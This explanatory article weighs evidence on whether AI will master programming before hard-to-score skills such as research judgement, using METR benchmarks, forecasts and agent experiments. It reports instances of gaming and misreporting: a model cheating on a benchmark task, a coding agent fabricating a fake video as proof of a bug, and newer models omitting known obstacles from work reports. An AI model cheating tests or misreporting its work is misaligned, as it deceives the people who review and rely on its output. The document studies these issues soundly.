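# Will AI master programming before skills that are hard to score, and why?

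## What is the forecast, and what makes a skill hard to score?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text, including computer code. They have improved faster at programming than at most other intellectual work. One difference is that a computer can run a program against a set of tests and show within seconds whether it passed. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an essay is good or whether a research question deserves two years of a laboratory's time.

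A *hard-to-score skill*, often called "hard-to-verify" or "non-verifiable", is a cognitive skill whose results nobody can grade quickly, cheaply and with agreement among graders. Two examples are writing good prose and research judgement. Research judgement, which AI researchers often call "research taste", is the skill of choosing questions, experiments and interpretations. An *easy-to-score task* is one whose result a program or a short check can grade reliably.

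The forecast claims that AI will become superhuman at programming within about two decades, and that it will do so before it succeeds at hard-to-score skills. The first claim could be true and the second false if, for example, AI surpasses the best programmers by 2040 but acquires excellent research judgement first. Testing the second claim also requires the same standard for both kinds of skill. If AI must beat every living engineer to count as a programmer but need only match a competent novelist to count as a writer, we would learn little from the comparison about the effect of scoring.

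The forecast has no standard wording, but Steinhardt (2023), a machine-learning researcher, came close to both halves of it in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which extrapolated past rates of progress to a hypothetical language model of 2030. He expected the model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. In machine-learning research, he expected it to run experiments and write up the results by itself, while graduate students and research scientists still chose the direction and judged the output. He thought mathematics was different because a computer can check the work, and he predicted that the model would outcompete most professional mathematicians. Scoring was only part of his reasoning. He also made a "very rough" guess that the model would run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside steering, and that limit would apply to any long task, whether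 or not anyone could grade the result.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, makes a related but looser claim about the order in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. He thinks it plausible that for several years AI will be vastly superhuman in formal domains such as mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Those jobs involve much besides hard-to-score judgement, so his scenario could come true for reasons unrelated to scoring.

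### How superhuman?

"Superhuman programming" can mean at least three things. The weakest is winning programming contests, where organisers set a precise problem and score solutions with hidden tests. A stronger version is outperforming the best engineers, at lower cost, on any coding task that someone can specify. The strongest is doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes finding out what users need, persuading a manager to drop a bad idea and deciding when a product is good enough to release.

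How much it means to say that AI will master programming before hard-to-score skills depends on what counts as programming. The claim is almost trivial for contests, which are designed to be easy to score. It nearly contradicts itself for the whole job, because an AI that does everything a good engineer does has already mastered several hard-to-score skills. The claim is most informative for specified coding tasks, which fall between the two.

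*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario of near-term AI development, gives the best-known definition, that of a *superhuman coder*. With such a system, a leading AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would finish the coding tasks of AI research in, on average, a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer takes. A company with 100 research engineers could thus run 3,000 agents, each doing in one day what its best engineer does in thirty, which for coding tasks alone amounts to 90,000 copies of that engineer.

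The definition covers tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise, including implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or choosing among them ("ideation/prioritization"). It therefore already separates the two kinds of skill, and a system with poor research judgement could qualify as a superhuman coder. However, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company.

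Some of the work covered by the definition of a superhuman coder is also hard to score. One of the two forecasting methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scoring functions, and estimates the distance from top marks there to a superhuman coder. One milestone along the way is a system that can build large pieces of software when given clear instructions and unit tests (small automated checks of individual parts). A later milestone is a system that can do the same work from a vague description and without tests. Lifland and Jurkovic call the difference the "feedback loops" gap, and they treat the loss of an external grade as a separate obstacle within programming. Lifland's median for crossing the gap was 6 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 45 months; Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and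 the combined figure from professional forecasters was about 18. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how far RE-Bench scores fall when a system can no longer make several attempts and keep the one the scoring function rates highest. That is thin evidence, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the whole exercise relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The successor to that model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a plainer milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace all the coders on a project to build artificial general intelligence. The model tracks research taste separately. Automated coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while automated research taste lets it choose better experiments and learn more from them. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, needs research taste equal to the top human researcher's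 and makes all human researchers obsolete. It must also do the coding, so by definition it cannot arrive before coding is automated. AI Futures Project leaves open how good an AI's research taste will be when the Automated Coder arrives, treating it as a quantity to estimate.

### Four parts of scorability

How easy a result is to score depends on four things: how much a grade costs, how long it takes to arrive, whether competent judges agree on it, and how hard it is to raise the grade without improving the work.

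Scoring a skill can require the attention of people who know enough to judge it, and they may be scarce. The research organisation Ought, which worked on applying machine learning to open-ended questions, discussed a related problem in its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. People turn to experts because the experts know more than they do, and for the same reason they cannot easily check the experts' work. The talk's main example is a person deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery, who gets a confident "yes" from one adviser and a confident "no" from another and has no quick way to tell which adviser deserves to be paid.

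In the same example, delay makes scoring hard. It can take years to see how a decision turned out, and even then, as Ought pointed out, the outcome can be hard to interpret.

Judges may disagree for two reasons. They may be tired or careless, in which case averaging the scores of more judges helps. They may also want different things, in which case adding judges shows how much they disagree but doesn't settle the dispute. Ought contrasted increasing a company's revenue, which anyone can check in the accounts, with increasing the value the company creates for society, where the answer may depend on the views of whoever is asking.

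Resistance to gaming is the least obvious of the four, because a grade can track quality well until somebody optimises for it. Time spent on a page may be a fair sign that a reader found something valuable, but Ought cited Facebook's news feed as a case where software that maximises that time keeps people scrolling instead. Programming tasks can be gamed too. Lifland and Jurkovic had to drop one RE-Bench task because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR, which built the benchmark, had not found a prompt that made the model attempt the task without cheating. They dropped another because models could succeed at it by luck.

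*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives a similar breakdown, starting from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language commentary by NOTA6 (2026), lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: an objective right answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, low noise, and a graded reward that can rank answers instead of just passing or failing them. Most of these map onto cost, delay and agreement. "Low noise" means that the check correlates closely with real quality, but a correlation found among ordinary answers may not hold for answers produced to exploit the check, so gaming should be treated as a separate factor.

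A single software project can include tasks that range from very easy to very hard to score. Suppose a chain of clinics commissions a system that lets patients book appointments.

| Part of the project | Who or what grades it | Cost and delay | Agreement | How to win the grade without the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses double bookings | Automated tests | Seconds, almost free | Complete, once the team has settled the tests | Code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers |
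| It stays fast with thousands of patients online | A simulated rush of users | Minutes, some computing cost | Nearly complete | Tuning for the simulated traffic alone |
| A new engineer can follow the documentation | Experienced reviewers | An hour or so of each reviewer's time | Partial | Length, tidy headings, a confident tone |
| The design stays easy to change | The engineers who later have to change it | Years | Weak, since later trouble has many possible causes | A fashionable structure that impresses reviewers |
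| The clinics should have such a system at all | Patients, staff and managers | Years, with no second set of clinics for comparison | Depends on whose interests count | High booking numbers because the telephone line has closed |

"Programming" is therefore a poor name for one end of the scale, because AI systems can practise against a test only on the tasks in the upper part of this table, while engineers are paid to do all of them. A task's place in the table can also move. The clinics could give the documentation to twenty newcomers and time how long each takes to make a small change, which costs more than asking a reviewer but produces a result that is harder to dispute. The easy rows also depend on the hard ones, because a person had to decide which cases mattered before any test could run. If that person never thought of a patient who books in one time zone and attends in another, a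 perfect score will not reveal the omission.

### How training uses a grade

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. The process is the same for poems and programs, and nobody has to grade the predictions because the text already contains the correct answers.

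In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from its own attempts. It produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite or a proof checker (a program that confirms every step of a formal proof). This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model tries many answers to each problem, and training pushes it towards those that the verifier accepts.

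An essay has no verifier, but developers can train a separate model, called a *reward model*, to predict human or expert judgements. For instance, people might compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can then grade thousands of answers that no person reads. Developers can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade open-ended answers. Both methods make grading faster and cheaper, but they don't resolve disagreements among the judges who supplied the examples or wrote the criteria, and the model being trained can learn to score well without giving better answers.

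### Why people worried about the order

The distinction predates useful AI programming. In *Our Mission*, an undated statement, Ought predicted that machine learning would transform any area with abundant data and easily measured objectives, and it gave tools for "semi-automated programming and engineering" as an example. It doubted that machine learning would do as much for thought and reflection, such as understanding why some countries prosper or helping a person work out what to do with their life. Machine learning works best with a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective, and Ought argued that support for thinking lacks all three. It is unclear how a person and a system should interact when the aim is to help the person think. Thinking happens mostly inside heads, so a record of inputs and outputs leaves out the steps between them. And people value thinking for the better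 plans and outcomes it leads to, which produces "sparse, delayed rewards".

Part of this is out of date, because language models now write out intermediate reasoning at length, so less of it is missing. The difficulty about objectives remains, and it is why Ought cared which skills AI would master first. Ought found it hard to see how humanity could make good use of its long-term future without AI that helps people reflect on what they want.

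Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), based a warning on the same contrast. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) observed that persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them figure out what is true, and that reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. He argued that machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured result. In the slower of the two catastrophes he described, human deliberation about the future gradually loses influence to reasoning honed by trial and error, and society drifts towards whatever is easy to measure.

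Christiano was writing about goals, though, and the forecast is about skills. An AI could have excellent judgement about what is true and still spend its time persuading people, if its owners reward persuasion. A lag in hard-to-score skills would make his scenario more likely, but the scenario could still happen after those skills catch up.

Ought thought hard-to-score work could be made easier to score. It proposed "factored evaluation", in which a judge who cannot grade an answer asks simpler subquestions, other judges grade the answers to those, and the process repeats until each piece is small enough to check directly. In its experiments, a judge had to decide, without reading the relevant article, whether a wartime British plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp could have worked. Christiano, who donated to the organisation and sat on its board, described a harsher version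 in *Ought*, in which a malicious expert argues for the wrong answer and the experiment fails if the judge picks it. The early experiments used questions with known right answers, so they tested whether the method works when judges lack knowledge, but not whether it works when they want different things.

### Effort or structure

If hard-to-score skills do lag behind programming, there are two broad explanations. The first, the *effort explanation*, is that AI companies put less money, data and attention into them. These companies employ programmers, sell to programmers and use code in their own research, so they invested more in programming. On this explanation, prose and research judgement would now be roughly level with programming if they had received the same resources, and a change of priorities could still close the gap.

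According to the *structural explanation*, hard-to-score skills would lag even with equal effort, meaning equal spending, because grades that are slow, expensive, disputed or gameable provide less useful feedback for training. If a trustworthy grade for a research proposal costs a thousand times as much as a test run, the same budget buys a thousandth as many grades, and under this explanation, that shortfall is due to the task. How much the shortfall matters depends on *transfer*, the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. A model that learned good research judgement from practice at coding would need few grades for research proposals.

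## How close is AI to superhuman programming?

AI systems have outscored the best human teams at a major programming contest. They can complete fully specified coding tasks that take a skilled professional a day or more, but they fail at them too often to beat the best engineers. They are further from doing an engineer's whole job, partly because they lack judgement that tests don't measure.

### Contests

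The International Collegiate Programming Contest is the leading team competition for university students. At its world finals in September 2025, teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI announced that its system had solved all twelve in the same time. The best human team solved eleven, and a Google DeepMind system solved ten.

By that result, AI has reached the weakest kind of superhuman programming, except perhaps on price, since the contest didn't count the cost of computing. The result is weak evidence of how well AI would do programming at work, where engineers rarely get a complete problem statement and can't throw the code away afterwards.

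### Specified tasks

The best-known measure of progress on specified tasks is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The nonprofit METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear success criterion that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running commands) attempts each task six times.

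METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

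METR originally estimated time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

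On tasks at the length of its 50% horizon, a model may still succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with those tasks.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that much too conservative.

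The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate depends heavily on tasks that a model fails about as often as it passes. Once a model passes nearly everything, few such tasks are left, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. The longest tasks are also the ones for which METR most often had to guess how long a human would take. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval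 for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

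METR's time-horizon curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This affects comparisons among recent models less than comparisons between recent models and those of 2023, because the recent models all have horizons longer than 30 minutes.

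The other analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore better than the evidence for any particular number of hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

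Even if we knew AI's time horizon exactly, we would not know whether it beats the best engineers, because METR's human testers come to each task with little or no background. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and an engineer who knows the project could be much faster. Reliability is another obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate, so it fails about one in five well-specified tasks of that length, more than we would expect of a top engineer.

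A superhuman coder, as Lifland and Jurkovic defined it, would also have to be thirty times as fast as a company's best engineer. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Specified tasks in real work

Companies have begun to report how well AI agents do on tasks from the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, covers tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

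Ease of scoring can't fully explain the last figure. Writing serving code is programming, and a machine can measure how fast the code runs and whether it returns the right output, yet agents still failed three times in four. The task may be hard because it depends on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that an agent can't easily pick up.

These rates look low beside METR's horizons, a difference the writer Ramez Naam emphasizes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He calculates that projecting METR's trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

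Part of that gap comes from measuring human time in two different ways. Naam notes that METR's human times may be up to ten times what an expert in the particular field would need. If the difference were tenfold, the remaining gap would be three or four times at 80% success. At 50% there might be no gap, since a task that takes an insider three hours would take one of METR's testers thirty. The benchmark horizons in his comparison are also uncertain, because he projected them from general capability scores and nobody measured them directly. His article is good evidence that METR's hours aren't equivalent to hours of an experienced employee's work. It is weaker evidence that the growth in METR's series isn't real, given that OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

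Cost is harder to judge. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, more than most engineers earn. List prices aren't OpenAI's own costs, and one researcher may run many agents at once, so these figures don't show what it would cost to replace one engineer. But they are high enough that we can't assume AI would do the work "at lower cost".

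The most impressive results come from tasks with unusually complete specifications. AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The port came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day, so the engineer cannot have read most of it carefully.

The engineer could skip reading it because Bun already existed. The agents could consult the old code whenever the right behaviour was in doubt, and Bun's existing tests could show whether the new version behaved the same way. Years of earlier work had settled which features Bun should have and which odd cases it should handle. A port is therefore close to an ideal easy-to-score task. The case shows that an enormous project can be within reach of AI if there is a good enough reference to check the work against. It doesn't show that agents could have designed Bun, or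 that the Rust version will be easy to change in five years.

### Passing the tests and being fit to use

Most engineers' work isn't checked against a set of correct answers. In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a *pull request*, which joins the project only if a maintainer accepts, or "merges", it. Maintainers consider more than whether the code works, and METR has twice compared this kind of judgement with the results of automatic tests.

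METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent worked without seeing the tests that the original human author had written, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per issue. They judged that all 15, including the four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before a maintainer could merge them.

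| Defect | 4 pull requests that passed the tests | 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor quality, such as long-winded or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

The two columns are similar except in the first row. The percentages are rough because there are so few cases, but they suggest that passing the tests is a poor guide to the other qualities. The researchers estimated that the four passing pull requests would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

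Only some of these defects involve hard-to-score skills. Programs can check formatting and typing in seconds and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, but the human author's tests didn't cover those things. Documentation and brittleness are harder to score because someone has to read the code to judge them. METR also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours on its instructions, so project-specific prompts might have prevented some of the defects.

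The second study, METR (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from twelve open-source projects. An agent passes an issue if its change satisfies a set of automatic tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which are a common complaint.

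METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, rejecting about a third of the work that they or their colleagues had once approved. This directly measures how much competent judges disagree about code quality. METR counted 68% as a full score, so an AI with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others for errors that better tests would have caught, such as breaking other parts of the project or not fixing the problem.

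The harder-to-score qualities that maintainers care about lag behind test results, but it is much less clear whether they are also improving more slowly. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower rise. The last gain in the series, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, even points the other way, because it was mostly in code quality.

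METR notes that each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. It thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer.

Both studies are also getting old. The newest model in either is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the maintainers' review with the models of 2026. By November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, several generations after the GPT-5 that METR's maintainers saw. Newer models may write much better code, but their other qualities don't necessarily improve with it. OpenAI's safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.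 A reviewer who relies on such a report will approve work they would have rejected if the report had been more complete.

### When the automatic score is wrong

The METR studies show tests that are too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A second OpenAI audit that year found faulty scoring in the harder SWE-bench Pro too.

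METR's maintainers had also looked for tests that reject correct code, and they found almost none. Among 27 issues where the automatic grader had failed an AI's change, they would have accepted the change in only one. The two results are compatible, because even when a test could reject good code, the AI's change may have been bad anyway. Still, programming is considered easy to score because of tests like these, and for years developers compared their models on a set in which about one problem in six had tests that could reject a correct answer.

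Agents can also fabricate evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu describes asking a coding agent which change to a program had introduced a bug, then asking for a video as proof. The agent made a convincing fake by building an artificial browser environment in which the bug seemed to appear at the right moment. Luu found out only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand.

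Luu concluded that programmers should test far more and review less. He had spent a decade at Centaur, a chip designer that had no routine code review and almost no handwritten tests. Instead, about 1,000 machines ran day and night, generating random tests for the designers' work. Luu thinks a similar process lets agents produce better software than any team that relies on reviewers. If he is right, some of the work that seems to require hard-to-score judgement just lacks enough tests, which money could fix. But random tests can't show whether a feature is worth having, and Centaur needed about 20 engineers who worked only on testing, as many as it had designers.

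### The whole job

The software engineer Alex Ewerlöf goes further in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), arguing that even the coding is not nearly done and that code will be among the last things current language models take over. He reasons that a report or a social media post can be slightly wrong and still do its job, while a computer will reject a program with an error in its logic. He says models write working code because developers feed the errors back to them until most are solved or hidden.

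Ewerlöf's view is nearly the reverse of the forecast that AI will master programming before skills that are hard to score, though both start from the strict checks on code. A strict check makes a task harder to pass but easier to learn from. Measurements on self-contained tasks are evidence against Ewerlöf's view, since agents now pass strict checks on work that takes a professional many hours.

He is more persuasive about what happens after the code runs. He says most of the cost of software comes from keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable, and that somebody has to understand a system well enough to repair it when it fails. He agrees that nobody needs to read the code for prototypes and personal tools. For hospitals, banks and aircraft, he wants a person who can be held to account, because an AI can't be fined or sent to prison. That last argument is about law and trust. It would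 be a reason to keep people in the job even if an AI did every part of it better, so it doesn't explain why AI can't yet do the work.

Evidence from the use of AI fits the view that writing code is only part of a programmer's job. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that AI raised the number of pull requests to 2.09 times what it had been. But pull requests are only proposed changes, and counting them doesn't measure their quality. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

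Together, those figures mean that up to 2.8 times the activity yielded 1.3 times the releases. One explanation is that agents speed up the work that tests can check, but the code then waits for people to review it, decide whether it belongs in the product and judge when the product is ready. Alternatively, agents may produce more code for the same result, or the extra releases may not have happened yet. Even a team with perfect reviewers might have had no more features that users wanted. Choosing those features is one of the hardest parts of the job to score, and agents that pass every test they are given could still be poor at it.

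## How far behind are the hard-to-score skills?

How AI compares with people varies widely across hard-to-score skills. AI agents can't yet turn an open research question into a publishable paper, and specialists find their scientific writing hard to follow. They do much better on self-contained office documents, and in text conversations they change more minds than champion debaters do. These results can't be compared directly because the judges, human competitors and standards for success differ.

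### Research judgement

The most direct evidence on research judgement comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's authors then graded the answer to their question as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model for tabular data has changed in character.

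Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of AI use and rented processors for its experiments. The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

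The research itself was poor. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and kept finding serious flaws, but both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

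Some of the failures had little to do with hard-to-score judgement. Both papers ran past a nine-page limit, which a program could check instantly. Both agents also stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although they could see the balance at any time. The low grades therefore reflect trouble managing a long project as well as judging research.

The agents' papers weren't borderline, so other reviewers would probably have rejected them too, but nobody measured how far reviewers would agree. Each paper received one set of scores, from people who knew that an AI had written it and who had already answered the same research question in their own way. Some of the experiment's organisers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. At NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference to which the human authors had submitted their papers,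 two committees have twice reviewed the same submissions and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

The agents were also held to a demanding human standard, since the authors had spent months on their questions and used far more processor time. No human researcher attempted the same question in six days, so the experiment shows that the agents fell short of publishable work but not how far they trail a typical researcher under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all they had. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent found realistic data to test its ideas on. Nobody has reported repeating the experiment with the stronger models released since.

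Agents do much better at research when a number defines success. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In such work an agent can make a change and keep it if the number improves. It has no such number for deciding which hypothesis to spend another week on, or whether a test failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was too small. The comparison isn't controlled, because these tasks also differ from the two NeurIPS questions in length and subject.

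AI may be better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so a tool that rejects everything would have given the same results. The AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, which may be why the agents treated all the flaws as equally important. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

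### Research inside AI companies

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work cover far more tasks but provide less evidence about judgement. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* analyses the figures for January to July 2026. Without human help, agents finished 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and Naam's later, adjusted estimate of that length was 16 minutes. Agents did no better in July than over the whole period.

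However, most of these tasks didn't test research judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers mainly used agents for implementation, experiments and related technical work, and rarely for high-level planning. The 15-minute figure therefore covers a mix of work that includes a lot of programming, so it can't be used to measure how far research judgement lags behind programming.

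Success rates by type of work don't follow the order that ease of scoring would predict. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. One might have expected communication to come last, because the quality of an explanation is a matter of opinion, while a program can check much of the infrastructure work.

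One possible reason is that a colleague will accept a mediocre summary, whereas broken code fails when someone runs it. The communication tasks may also have been shorter, and researchers, who choose what to delegate, may have kept the difficult explanations for themselves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise in success rates between March and October.

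OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

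This is some evidence that AI has begun to contribute research ideas in at least one area, but it relies on a few employees recalling how they reached an idea, which is hard to do accurately even when no AI is involved. According to Infobae, one researcher among them had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long, but others said that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking.

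Researchers find agents extremely useful despite the agents' poor judgement. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. When OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%.

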